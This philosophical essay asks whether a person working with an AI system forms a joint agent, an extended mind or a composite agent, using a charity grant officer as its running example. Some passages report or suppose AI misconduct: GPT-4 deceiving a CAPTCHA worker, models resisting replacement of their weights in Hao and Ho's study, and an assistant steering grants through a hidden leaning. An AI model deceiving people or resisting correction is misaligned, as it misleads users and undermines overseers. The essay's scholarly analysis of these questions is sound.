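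Participants must be ready to help each other if help is needed and not too burdensome, because each intends that the other does their part too. If a parish clerk's number is out of service, the AI system should look for another one, and if it can't read a scanned page, the officer should type out the figures. An AI system with internet access can easily find a telephone number, but it would do that for anybody who asked, so its help doesn't tell us much about whether it is committed to the check. It would be better evidence if the system offered help the officer hadn't asked for and declined requests that would undermine the check.

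Each participant's intention must last only as long as the other's does. Bratman uses this interdependence to answer David Velleman's worry that people can intend only what they take to be up to them, and a joint activity isn't up to any one participant. Bratman replies that I can intend that we act if I can count on my intention to help sustain yours, and on the two together to lead to the action. The officer's intention easily meets the interdependence condition, because if the AI system went offline, she would stop intending that they check the operator and start intending to do it herself. The AI system's stored plan, however, may outlast her intention. In *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, an unresolved objective stays pending even if nobody mentions it again, so if the officer quietly gave up on the bus service, the AI system could go on collecting documents for a joint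 check that had ended. *Use and Disuse* (2026) offers a possible remedy, instructing a model to keep a stack of purposes and to record with each one when it has succeeded and when it can no longer be pursued. The officer's withdrawal could count as the end of the purpose.

The participants also have to respond to each other's intentions and actions in ways that serve the joint activity. Two soldiers fighting to the death respond to each other closely, but not for the sake of something they are doing together. Suppose a council tells the officer that the main road will close for four months. The AI system should recalculate the fuel costs for the diversion, and if it finds that the insurance doesn't cover the new route, she should change what she asks the operator. Current systems are fairly good at this kind of replanning. *Acting with AI* grants that they adjust to feedback, break goals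 into steps and maintain context, but regards this as an imitation of shared planning. One sign of imitation would be that the AI system responded only to the officer's latest message. If she asked for a shorter summary, it might leave out the gap in the insurance, which would defeat the purpose of the check.

Finally, all of this must be common knowledge, which means that both participants know it and that it is out in the open between them that they do. A written plan that the officer and the AI system both edit seems to provide this, since each entry shows that its author has read the previous ones. But a shared file can coordinate agents that don't know they are sharing it. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), nobody told the agents that any other agent existed, and the instructions described the memory store as for their own convenience. One model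 never saved an intermediate result there in 100 trials, and another did so in 9 of 50, but when a partner's result was present, all four models tested for this read it. The paper notes that none of this establishes an intention to coordinate. *Acting with AI* goes further and denies that current AI systems can take part in genuine common knowledge, but it cites only a 2004 paper in support, and its legal argument doesn't depend on the point.

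Even a pair that met all seven conditions would fit Bratman's account awkwardly, because he restricts it to cases where no participant has authority over another. It covers two people singing a duet but not an orchestra with a conductor. The officer has authority over the AI system, because the officer can overrule it, rewrite its instructions or switch it off.

### Does the AI system intend anything?

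Most of these conditions presuppose that the AI system has intentions, and a file labelled "pending intentions" doesn't show that it does. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) looked for intentions inside a language model. Their three criteria for a goal draw largely on Bratman's theory of individual planning: the model should settle on the goal before acting, be able to reach it by different means, and keep it active while carrying it out.

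The researchers gave a 32-billion-parameter coding model programming tasks with two to four steps, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They focused on 122 of its attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier text to the point where the model is writing. They could often use the output of these heads to produce a correct plain-English description of the next step before the model began writing it. This worked about 60 per cent of the time at the end of the preceding line and over 90 per cent a few tokens (short pieces of text) later. When they inserted the same signal while the model was writing in another programming language, the model usually carried out the same step in that language. The signal remained recognisable while the model wrote the step, though it faded towards the end.

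However, Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly works out the goal again, by rereading the task description and comparing it with what it has written so far, rather than carrying the goal forward. Their evidence is that when they changed what the selected heads read from the task description partway through a step, the model switched to a different step.

This is good evidence that a language model can have something that works like a goal over a few lines of code, but weaker evidence about a plan that has to last three days. Another language model graded the descriptions and gave credit for partial matches, and Sen Sharma and colleagues add that models of this size don't reliably persist when they meet an obstacle. An intention is supposed to resist being dropped without a reason. If the AI system works out its goal afresh from the text in front of it, that resistance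 has to come mostly from the text. Anyone who edits the stored plan overnight changes what the system will pursue in the morning, without having to persuade it.

The goal also originates with the officer. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) discusses a well-known test in which GPT-4 asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA for it. When the worker jokingly asked if it was a robot, GPT-4 reasoned that it shouldn't reveal that it was. The humans running the test had set the overall goal, but the plan to deceive arose along the way. According to the paper, such cases involve a limited analogue of an intention. Intentions can originate in someone else's instructions, as most employees' intentions at work do.

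*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating these models as people, is more sceptical. It finds no strong evidence that they have the intentionality or the forms of agency that users attribute to them. Some argue that a model's words can refer to things in the world because the model relies on a mapping between its internal states and those things. The overview argues that even if this is right, it doesn't follow that the model uses the mapping intentionally. The sentence "I'll check the insurance" could be meaningful even if the AI system didn't intend to check anything.

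This evidence suggests that an AI system with a stored plan could do much of what Bratman's theory asks of an intention, as long as the plan stays in place and the system keeps consulting it. Someone who thinks intending is just playing the role Bratman describes could accept that the system intends the bus check. Searle couldn't, because he holds that a we-intention is a state of mind, whatever role it plays.

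### Whether an AI can owe the officer anything

For Gilbert, whether an AI system can share an intention depends on whether it can be a party to a joint commitment. She does not treat a shared intention as a matter of personal intentions, so the system's lack of them needn't be decisive.

The AI can produce the words of a commitment. On the first morning it writes, "I'll have the accounts done by Thursday," and the officer replies that she'll have called the councils by then. Between two people, this exchange would normally express readiness on both sides. Shussett reports that, for Velleman, a commitment to act can exist in speech or writing as well as in a mind, and people share it by making it public. But his theory also requires something to connect the words to the deed, which in people is the wish not to have spoken falsely. An AI system would need a substitute, such as a program that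 turns each promise into a scheduled task. Without one, it might promise something it cannot deliver, a problem that *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines.

Gilbert's rule that nobody can withdraw alone is harder to satisfy. The officer can close the program on Wednesday without asking for the AI system's agreement, and few people would think she needed it. Some philosophers find the rule too strict even for people. If participants may leave on their own, closing the program doesn't count against a shared intention.

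The obligations are the main obstacle. Suppose the AI system misses the Thursday deadline. The officer may send it an angry message, but that message is a real rebuke only if the AI system itself owes her the work. A duty the software company owes the charity would not be enough. The officer must also owe the AI system her part of the plan. If she forgets to call the councils, the AI system can send her a reminder, but on Gilbert's account it would also be entitled to complain, and it is hard to say what she would have deprived it of by forgetting.

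Gilbert holds that the obligations of acting together aren't ordinary moral ones, and that they bind even people who were coerced into taking part. On her view, an AI system might therefore have these obligations even if it isn't a moral agent, provided it can enter a joint commitment. She treats joint commitment as basic and doesn't analyse it further, so there is no list of capacities to check the AI system against.

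Bratman denies that these obligations are essential to acting together. In one of his examples, two fans of Ayn Rand sing together after each has told the other "no obligations". If one stops in the middle of a verse, the other may be surprised but has no grounds for complaint. If that counts as singing together, then the officer and the AI system could check the operator together without owing each other anything. The example is persuasive for short, casual activities but less so for three days of work in which each relies on the other's results, because people who depend on each other that much usually do acquire obligations. Bratman can explain those as ordinary moral obligations that come from the assurances people give each other. On his account, the officer and the AI system could then act together without the mutual accountability that two human colleagues would have.

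### Partners with fewer capacities

Both accounts may be too demanding even for some humans. Elisabeth Pacherie argues in *Framing Joint Action* that Gilbert's account involves more obligation than a shared intention needs and that Bratman's requires too much sophistication. Young children appear to cooperate intentionally long before they can reason about what others know of their intentions. In *Intentional joint agency* (2013), she therefore proposes a "lite" form of shared intention, in which each participant thinks of themselves as a member of a team, expects the other to do the same, works out what would be best for the team, and intends to do their part of it.

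This would remove the most elaborate of Bratman's conditions, that the AI system have an intention about the officer's intention. But the system would need to think of itself as a member of the team. A line in its instructions saying "you and the officer are a team" might lead it to choose what is best for both of them, but it might equally lead it only to write "we" more often. The officer could check by looking at a case where the system could finish its own part sooner by leaving her with twice as much work. A team member would take the slower route.

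Pacherie's conditions are still the same for both participants. In *Quasi-Sociality*, Strasser and Schwitzgebel (2023) consider relaxing this symmetry, suggesting that some interactions with AI systems may be neither mere tool use nor proper social interaction, and that future language models might be junior participants in asymmetric joint actions. *From tools to social agents* supports such asymmetry on the grounds that different beings can realise the same social abilities in different ways. It looks for the minimum an artificial partner would need to act and coordinate.

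Joint activity can be asymmetric. When a parent and a three-year-old lay a table, the parent keeps the whole plan in mind and coordinates what they both do, while the child carries spoons. In the bus check, the officer could similarly be the one who intends the joint activity and makes sure the plans mesh, while the AI system pursues the goal and adjusts to what she does.

This is probably the most accurate description of much current work with AI, but it needs a lower limit. A satnav also pursues a destination, predicts where the driver is going and adjusts when she misses a turning, but hardly anyone would say the two are travelling together. One difference is that the satnav can't question the plan. An AI system that suggests calling the insurer before the councils, and gives way when the officer explains why not, takes some part in deciding how they do the check. If it only carries out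 the next instruction, the comparison with the satnav is fair, however fluent its replies.

### From a shared action to a third agent

If the officer and the AI system fully pass Bratman's test, he would say that they form a "causal agent" in a modest sense, because their connected plans together have effects in the world. But he doesn't think that such a group is normally the subject of the shared intention. Following Donald Davidson, he argues that nothing can intend one thing while having hardly any other attitudes. To intend to check a bus operator, a subject needs beliefs about buses and money, and some aim that the check serves. The officer has all this. She and the AI system may share only the check, which ends when they file their findings.

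Gilbert disagrees, because she holds that every joint commitment creates a "plural subject" that has the intention. If she is right, even two people on a short walk form a third subject. That subject could still lack most of what List and Pettit require of an agent. The walkers may have no joint view about anything except the walk, and if they did have another, nothing would lead them to correct it.

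A pair that shares an action is a composite agent only if it also has beliefs and goals that extend beyond any one plan and constrain the next. If the officer and the AI system shared only a plan to check the operator, they are finished once the operator fails the check, and what happens next depends on what each of them wants. A composite agent would still have its goal, and anything it learned from the check about small operators would affect the next transport application.

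A sceptic could say that these additions are only more shared intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this worry about Pettit's argument for group minds. If a group's views are consistent because every member intends to keep them consistent, those intentions may explain everything. The objection has some force against a pair whose members deliberately maintain their record together. It is weaker when the members don't intend anything jointly, and List and Pettit think such group agents are possible.

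Pettit usually has individuals undertaking to reason as a group, but Shussett reports that List and Pettit also allow a group agent to exist without a joint intention in certain circumstances. Most philosophers who write on the subject think that a group agent must have a group intention. List and Pettit can agree that it needs goals of its own, but their conditions for agency are functional, so they don't require its members to intend something together. They also point out that the members of a terrorist cell may not know of each other's existence, in which case they can hardly have interlocking plans.

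The charity could arrange its screening in the same way. Suppose the officer receives ten applications each week and assumes that a colleague chose them. The AI system receives her decisions as a column of data labelled "outcome", with no sign that a person made them. The board's procedure compares each new decision with the record, sends contradictions back to the officer or the AI to resolve, and looks for a replacement whenever a funded project fails. The officer and the AI make no agreement and don't know of each other, so they don't count as acting together on even the weakest account. But if the procedure reliably keeps the grants directed at the same goal and corrects its own mistakes, the arrangement could meet List and Pettit's conditions for an agent.

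## Whether the AI is a partner or part of the person's own thinking

Partners who share a plan are still two agents. But someone who consults an AI system all day may come to treat it more like a memory than a colleague. Suppose the officer dictates her impressions to the AI system after every site visit, and over two years she stops trying to remember them herself. When an applicant's name comes up, she asks the system what she thought of them. If its notes are part of her memory, the officer is the only agent in the pair. She would be an extended person, someone whose own thinking takes place partly outside her body. Her goals would still be her own, whereas a composite agent may have goals that neither member holds.

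### Otto's notebook

In the computer game Tetris, players rotate falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Rotating a shape 90 degrees takes about a second in the imagination but about 0.3 seconds with a button, including the time to select the button. Clark and Chalmers, in *The Extended Mind*, take these figures from David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates the shape as fast as the button does. If using the implant is thinking, they see no good reason to deny that using the button is too. Under their parity principle, a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would readily call it thinking if it happened inside the head.

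Clark and Chalmers extend their argument about thinking to beliefs with the example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga hears about the same exhibition, remembers the address, and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address, and Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook. They reject the alternative that Otto believed only that the notebook contained the address, because every explanation of what he does would then need an extra step about the notebook. They consider adding that step as pointless as explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory.

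Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case a clear one. He rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get the information in it, and he automatically accepts what he reads. Finally, each entry is there because he consciously accepted it at some point. They aren't sure that a belief needs this last feature, since people might pick up beliefs subliminally.

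### Testing the officer's assistant

The officer's AI system does fairly well on constant availability. She can't consult it in the shower, but Otto can't read his notebook there either, and Inga doesn't lose her beliefs when she falls asleep. Software updates are a bigger problem, because a new version of the AI system may summarise the same notes differently, whereas the words in Otto's notebook stay the same from one day to the next.

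Whether the officer has easy access depends on how the system finds things. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) describe a common method in *ChatGPT, extended*. They used it to build "Digital Andy", a chatbot that answers questions using Clark's philosophical writings. They cut 58 of his publications into passages and converted each passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. When a user asks a question, the program converts the question in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers, and gives them to a language model along with the question. If the officer's system works like this, it could store a note about a bus operator's temper for years without ever retrieving it, because none of her questions were close enough in meaning. Human memory has similar gaps, so this doesn't rule out the system as part of her thinking.

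Smart and colleagues considered whether the store of passages made the language model, rather than its user, an extended system, and concluded that it didn't. Clark, a proponent of the original argument, co-wrote the paper, so he doesn't think that looking things up regularly is enough, at least for a machine.

Automatic trust is the hardest condition to meet. Adams and Aizawa's *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* quotes a later version of it, in which Clark says that the person shouldn't usually give the information the critical scrutiny they would give another person's opinion. AI systems sometimes invent things, so a careful officer checks what they tell her, which means she isn't treating the system as her own memory. A careless officer would meet the condition more easily, but the condition describes how people relate to their memories and shouldn't be read as advice.

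The officer may also trust the system for some purposes and not others. She might accept its record of what she said in May without question but dispute its ranking of forty applications. Clark and Chalmers allow for this, since they think a waiter who knows someone's favourite meals could hold that person's beliefs about food but no others.

The fourth condition, past acceptance, may matter more for an AI system than it did for the notebook. The officer consciously accepted her notes when she dictated them, but she never held the views expressed in the ranking that the system worked out overnight. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025) coin the word "midtended" for processes of this kind in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*. Such processes fall between intentionally creating something and extending one's mind into a tool. The notes are therefore a good candidate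 for part of the officer's memory, while the ranking is closer to advice.

### Being connected and being a part

Adams and Aizawa think the whole argument rests on the coupling-constitution fallacy, the mistake of inferring that something is part of a mind because it interacts closely with one. They mock this inference with a riddle in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because someone coupled it to a mathematician. Similarly, nerve cells make muscles contract but aren't part of the muscles.

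Adams and Aizawa propose that thinking has to involve non-derived content, which is content that doesn't depend on a convention. A stop sign means "stop" because people agreed that it would. People couldn't agree on a meaning for a particular group of brain cells, because nobody can pick out the right cells. The ink in Otto's notebook, like the stop sign, gets its meaning from convention.

Adams and Aizawa also argue that brains process information differently from devices such as DVD players, phones and personal computers, and that this is why brains can handle language, recognise faces in varied conditions and control a car when those devices can't. AI systems now do all three. They may still do them very differently from a brain, as Adams and Aizawa's argument requires, but we can no longer infer that difference from a lack of these abilities.

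AI systems may have non-derived content. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) consider several theories of what makes something a representation and argue that language models satisfy key conditions. If they are right, an AI system might meet Adams and Aizawa's requirement for thinking. That wouldn't show that its thinking belongs to the officer, because a colleague's thoughts also have non-derived content and nobody counts them as the officer's.

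One reply to the coupling objection is that a part of the mind doesn't have to resemble the rest, as long as it is well integrated with it. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* quotes Wilson and Clark, who describe inner and outer contributions as "highly distinct in nature, yet deeply integrated and complementary". On this view, it helps that the AI system keeps every note word for word while the officer remembers how an applicant made her feel. But integration also has to be defined, and *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* reports that theorists disagree about how. Some focus on the role a tool plays in someone's thinking, while others require the person to physically handle the tool.

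In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams (not Fred Adams) and Maher deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy. But they think that for thinking to spread across a system, close coupling is not enough, and the system as a whole must also take responsibility for its semantic activity, roughly for what it represents. Suppose the officer finds that the AI system recorded the wrong insurer. The officer and the AI system would do well on this test if together they corrected the entry and reconsidered the grants that relied on it. But the responsibility would then lie with the pair, which makes the pair look more like a composite agent than an extended officer.

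In a passage quoted in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, Clark says that human thinking sometimes extends into the environment, but that the organism remains its core and currently its most active element. The review questions whether a human always has to be at the centre and discusses "human-extended machine cognition". The grant screening could be an example if the AI system runs the process and asks the officer only whether she remembers anything bad about each applicant. She would then be more like a notebook for the system than the system would be for her.

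### Absorbing something that has goals

Otto's notebook has no preference about whether he goes to the museum, but an AI system may have goals, or at least consistent leanings, that come from its training or from someone else's instructions. Suppose the officer's system slightly favours large, well-documented charities. When she asks, "Who impressed me last spring?", it mentions those charities first. She trusts the answer as she would her own memory, and over the year more of the money goes to large charities.

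If the system is part of her mind, its leaning seems to be hers as well. The parity principle concerns function, and a leaning in the software that guides her choices functions much like one in her head. Clark and Chalmers even suggest that the waiter might be a case of extended desire. But the officer never chose to favour large charities, and might object if shown the figures. Automatic trust makes the problem worse, because the less she scrutinises the system, the better it qualifies as part of her mind and the more easily its leanings enter it.

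One could answer that people don't choose most of their desires. The officer may have got her fondness for theatre from her mother, and it is still her own. She can examine that fondness and decide how much weight to give it, but she may not know that the software has a leaning. The software company could also change that leaning in an update. Clark and Chalmers recognise that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person, and an unannounced update would be a plausible example.

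Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, favour treating AI as part of the person. They describe a "partial identity sharing" in which users take AI-generated preferences and patterns of reasoning into their picture of themselves. They also want people to remain responsible for setting goals and judging values. These two ideas are hard to combine, because a person who has absorbed the system's preferences will use them when she sets the goals. (Whether AI systems do change what people think is an empirical question, and several studies have tested it.)

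Gutoreva and colleagues suggest two ways to measure how closely a person and an AI are coupled: how much knowing the decisions of one helps predict the decisions of the other, or how far the person's conclusions depart from the AI's suggestions. Neither measure would show where the preferences came from. The officer and her system might agree either because it learned from her choices or because she stopped questioning it.

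### How an extender can widen or weaken a person's agency

In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) avoid part of this difficulty by definition. They discuss AI-extenders, José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold's term for AI devices that give a person a new mental ability and aren't autonomous. Their example is a taxi driver who knows her way around the city through a navigation app and would be nearly lost without it. The app doesn't seem like a partner, but it may be part of her sense of direction. They write the extended agent as A[E] and contrast it with A+E, a collective of a person and an autonomous machine.

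Telakivi and colleagues then ask whether an extender could affect someone's status as a moral agent. On their definition, a moral agent must be able to choose freely, consider what one ought to do in the light of moral reasons, and act on the result. In their thought experiments, a shirt that helps with impulse control gives Mari, who has severe borderline personality disorder, the ability to choose freely. A helmet that detects emotions lets Riku notice when he has upset someone, so he can take it into account. A pump that monitors Lisa's moods and releases chemicals to lift them helps her do what she already knows she should, though Telakivi and colleagues consider motivation harder to supply than the other two abilities.

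In three more cases, the device takes an ability away. Reko uses an assistant to plan his busy days, and it ends up making his choices. Jari's memory enhancer gives him vivid memories of things that never happened, and he starts to reason from them. Sari buys a device to make difficult moral decisions for her. At first she keeps doing the right thing, but the device's prompts don't feel like her own, and she gradually loses the motivation to follow them.

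The cases show that the same kind of arrangement can have opposite effects, but not how often each occurs, since the devices are hypothetical. An officer who forgets faces might use the AI system to treat returning applicants fairly, as Riku uses his helmet. If the system also drafts her reasons and decides what she reads, she may end up like Reko, signing things she didn't choose.

Telakivi and colleagues find it natural to count Mari's shirt as part of the agent but to describe Reko as an agent whom a device is holding back. They defend this difference by arguing that whatever provides the abilities of a moral agent belongs to that agent. The awkward consequence is that if Reko's assistant helps him in January and controls him by June, it has moved from inside the agent to outside, even though he has used it the same way throughout. They accept that the boundary of an agent needn't match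 the boundary of the processes it thinks with. For the officer, it may be more useful to ask about what they call the "final word", which a person may lose when AI enters her thinking.

### Supervised machines and trained dogs

An AI system can have its own goals without being the officer's partner or part of her. *Instrumental Robots* (Köhler, 2020) examines an argument by Sven Nyholm, who describes current AI as having supervised agency. The AI pursues a goal within a limited domain, following certain rules, while someone with authority watches and can stop it or take over. Nyholm regards this as a form of collaboration and compares it to an adult and a child robbing a bank together. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult started the robbery and would step in if necessary.

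Köhler agrees that such systems are supervised agents but denies that they collaborate. A self-driving car may intend to reach an address, and its passenger may intend to use the car to get home. Neither has to intend that the two of them drive home, so the journey can go just as well without meeting Bratman's first condition for a shared intention.

Köhler considers whether a theory that allows for authority would change this. Scott Shapiro suggested a way to extend Bratman's account to bosses and subordinates, which would fit the officer's case better than the original account does. The subordinate intends to adopt the boss's orders as part of their own plan and adjust the rest of it to fit, and the boss intends this too. But the extended account still requires the two to share the activity, which the passenger and the car need not do.

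Köhler compares such machines to working animals like transport horses and drug-sniffing dogs, which are agents with goals. A sniffer dog may only want its reward, while its handler wants to find the drugs. The dog's goal doesn't become the handler's, and the two needn't form a third agent. The officer can likewise use a system that leans towards large charities without taking on that leaning, provided she notices its effects and corrects for them. Otto doesn't watch for mistakes in his notebook the way a handler watches for the dog's.

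Nyholm and Köhler both ask who is responsible when a machine does harm, but their disagreement also helps in deciding how many agents there are. Köhler wrote mainly about self-driving cars, military robots and programs that play Go, and he leaves open the possibility that an AI could be built to share an intention. An AI system that keeps a plan for the bus check and objects when the officer's plan clashes with it is closer to such an AI than a car is. The officer must also be able to supervise the system in practice, and an officer who sees ten applications out of forty can't correct a leaning that shows only in the other thirty.

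### Instrumental, co-operative and integrated hybrids

*Cognition spaces* sorts pairs of people and AI systems along three axes that cover most of these possibilities: the complexity of the AI, the depth of exchange (including how long the connection lasts), and the degree of control the human has through feedback. Its diagram replaces human control with the complexity of the human's thinking. The two can differ, since a brilliant officer who never checks anything has a complex mind but little control. Control is the more useful axis here because it concerns who can correct whom.

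| Class | AI complexity | Human control | Exchange | Closest description of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | low | high | low | a person with a tool |
| Co-operative | high | depends on continued feedback | low to moderate | two agents |
| Integrated, regulated | high | strong | high | an extended person or a composite agent |
| Integrated, dysregulated | high | weak | high | a person who has lost the final word, or a composite agent |

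The last column is an interpretation, and it is loose in places. The classification puts the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the early chatbot ELIZA in the instrumental class. Köhler's instruments can be far more sophisticated, because his criterion is how people use them. In co-operative hybrids, each side can function alone, and the two work together only while their goals and behaviour overlap. This resembles two agents who share an action, although overlapping goals don't guarantee a shared intention.

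Integrated hybrids have a lasting internal structure, with perception and decisions spread across the person and the machine. In a regulated hybrid, the person can still monitor and restrain the whole. In a dysregulated one, the exchange is just as close, but the person's control has weakened and the pair amplifies errors instead of correcting them. Isolation or attachment to a chatbot that always encourages the person may have weakened it. According to *Cognition spaces*, highly able people can also become part of a dysregulated hybrid.

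Neither strong nor weak human control settles whether the pair is an extended person or a composite agent. Strong human control suggests an extended person, but the human member of a composite agent might also have a veto. Weak human control doesn't show that the pair is a composite agent, since the pair could be carrying out only the AI system's aims.

### What happens when they disagree

A disagreement about aims can help show whether the AI is a partner or part of the person's own thinking. Disagreements about facts are less helpful, because a person may well defer on facts even to a tool that is part of her own thinking. If Otto thinks the museum is on 51st Street but his notebook lists it on 53rd, he should probably go to 53rd. Similarly, the officer can trust her notes from May over her current memory without giving up any of her aims.

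Suppose she decides that the charity has neglected older people and wants half the money to go to them, but the AI system still ranks children's projects highest. If she is an extended person, the ranking will soon change to match her new aim, because it was only a means of pursuing what she wants. If children's projects stayed at the top, she would treat that as a fault, just as she would if she kept misremembering a name.

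In a composite agent, the officer's change of mind wouldn't by itself change the aim, because the aim would belong to the pair, and the money might keep supporting children. The pair could still change its aim, but only in the way it normally revises its commitments, and the officer might lose the argument.

The money could also keep going to children because the officer gives in to the AI system every time. To rule this out, the charity also has to change the AI system, for example by replacing it with one that favours sport. If the grants then move towards sport and the officer finds reasons to approve them, the pair's aims came from the AI system, and she is in much the same position as Reko. If the grants change when she changes her mind but not when the AI system is replaced, the aims are hers. If neither change shifts the grants, and the pair corrects for both, that is good evidence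 of a composite agent.

The test doesn't distinguish an extended person from someone using a tool, because the officer's aims prevail in both cases. To tell them apart, the charity could take the AI system away for a week. An officer who had used it as a tool would work more slowly but still know what she thought of the applicants, while an officer whose thinking had extended into it would have lost many of her own opinions.

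One grant round isn't enough evidence, since people also fail to act on their own aims. An officer who wants to fund older people but keeps accepting the usual ranking may be weak-willed, like a smoker who means to quit. The charity should give her time to notice the pattern and change the settings. If she and the system never disagree, the charity can test her by adding to a practice round a few applications that the system ranks highly but that she would have rejected when she started the job. If she rejects them, she still has aims of her own that she can use to judge the system's. If she accepts them, the charity should ask her why, because she may have changed her mind for good reasons.

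## Where the pair begins and ends

Several tests of the pair involve replacing the AI system, but it isn't obvious what counts as replacing it. Suppose that in June the software company retires the model behind the officer's AI system and moves her account to its successor. Her saved notes and instructions carry over, and the new model greets her in much the same tone. Whether the pair has lost a member or only had a software update depends on what the AI member was before the change.

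### Which AI is the member?

What Beckmann and Butlin (2026) call the individuation problem, in *Where is the Mind?*, is the problem of saying which processes in a language model belong to the same mind. They point out that it arises even for people who regard talk of AI minds as a useful fiction. It also arises for anyone who only wants to count the members of a pair.

The AI member of the pair could be the trained model, meaning the network's design and its weights. In that case, the officer has had one partner since January, and the upgrade ends the pair. But the model's weights are the same after three days on the bus check as they were before, so whatever the pair has learned about the operator must be stored somewhere else. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), rejects this option partly for that reason, and partly because one model behaves so differently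 in different conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it.

A running copy, meaning the particular hardware that runs the model, does change as it works. But one reply in a conversation may come from a data centre in New York and the next from one in Texas, and each machine serves many conversations at once. If the running copy were the AI member of the pair, the officer's pair might last for only one reply, and her partner would be helping other people, such as a dentist, at the same time.

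The remaining option is to define the AI by the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin favour a version they call the virtual instance, which is one model running through one conversation, on whatever hardware. Chalmers prefers the thread, because companies sometimes switch models mid-conversation and the user simply carries on. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) quotes his definition of a thread as a chain of instances, each of which receives the previous one's conversation history as its own context. If the officer kept to one conversation throughout the bus check, the thread lasted three days and would have continued through a model upgrade on the second day.

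Beckmann and Butlin object to threads because of how language models work. As a model reads and writes, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them to produce later tokens. Some of these results function like plans. When Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it", it represented the word "rabbit" before it began the line. If a different model took over after two words, it would receive only the text, because only the model that computed the stored results can use them. It would have to reread the conversation and form its own plan, perhaps for a different rhyme. But if the same model moves to another server, rereading recreates almost exactly the same results. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a change of model gives the conversation a new mind.

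If the model were replaced during the bus check, the damage would depend on how much the pair had written down. The first model might be halfway through a letter to the operator and not yet have requested the insurance certificate, and its successor might finish the letter without the request. If the request was already in the shared plan, the successor would find it there.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything persists through a conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* quotes his comparison with a medical practice where patients see a different doctor each time. Even complete notes don't turn the next doctor into the previous one. The essay replies that two doctors have different brains and different pasts, whereas two copies of a model have the same weights and nothing to remember except the conversation. That is a good reply when the model stays the same. But after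 the June upgrade, the officer has a different model working from the old notes, so Birch's comparison applies.

### The character and its memory

Most users would say they talk to an assistant with a recognisable character. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that such characters can have beliefs and desires, and that they don't exist inside any model. A character develops as the user and the model each predict the other and adjust. It can therefore survive a change of model as long as the new model can maintain it, much as the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride* survives although several men take the role in turn.

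Their argument relies on a view of belief close to Dennett's, which they also use to deny that some characters have minds of their own. When two friends play *Dungeons & Dragons*, an observer could attribute minds to the queen and the bard as well as the players, but the players' minds already explain everything that happens, so the extra two are unnecessary. The same reasoning would count against a composite agent if the officer and the AI system, taken separately, already explained every grant.

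If Keeling and Street are right, the AI member is a character that the officer helps to create through her questions and corrections, so a new officer would soon be working with a somewhat different character. That complicates any test in which the charity replaces one member and holds the other fixed. The charity could reduce the problem by giving the new officer the old conversations, but the character would still adapt to her.

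A small experiment by Beckmann and Butlin on one open model suggests that the same transcript can go with two different characters. They took a conversation in which the model had drifted into claiming to be conscious. Without changing the text, they altered the stored results for the model's earlier replies, moving them towards its usual assistant character. They then asked the model who it was, ten times with each version. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original results and a language model every time with the altered ones.

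Saved memory lets a character continue from one conversation to the next. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) describes this memory as mostly external storage, from which software copies notes back into the prompt. The new model in June may therefore receive the officer's preference for short summaries as a line of text, but it won't receive the way the old model weighed that preference against completeness unless somebody wrote that down too.

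How long the pair lasts varies quite a lot between the candidates. In the last column, the officer opens a new conversation for each of ten applications and uses the same model throughout.

| AI member | What ends the pair | The June upgrade | Pairs formed over ten applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | the officer stops using that model | ends it | one |
| Running copy | other hardware takes over | comes long after it has ended | ten or more, if the hardware changes each time |
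| Virtual instance | the conversation ends or the model changes | ends it | ten |
| Thread | the conversation ends | leaves it intact if the conversation continues | ten |
| Character with saved memory | the character or its memory is lost | leaves it intact if the new model keeps up the character | one |

An AI system may also act on a view of its own boundaries. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five open models on statements about what "I" refers to, such as the weights, the running process or the whole model family. The statements expressed no wishes or values. The researchers then asked the models whether to approve various changes. Models that identified with their weights rejected the replacement and deletion of those weights 45 percentage points more often than versions without this training did. But they approved their own shutdown 74 per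 cent of the time when an identical copy would take over the work, compared with 18 per cent when the replacement was unrelated.

These were choices in written scenarios, and a model's description of itself doesn't establish which thing the officer works with. But what the model identifies with could still affect the pair's decisions. An AI system that identified with its weights might advise against an upgrade that would improve the charity's grants, while one that identified with the pair's objective might recommend the upgrade.

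A composite agent's goals can outlast its members, so it could treat the June upgrade as a change of personnel, whichever candidate is the AI member. The choice of candidate matters more when the officer and the AI system only share a plan. If the AI system promised the accounts by Thursday and a different partner has taken its place by then, the officer has to find out whether the new partner accepts the plan.

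### The developer as a third party

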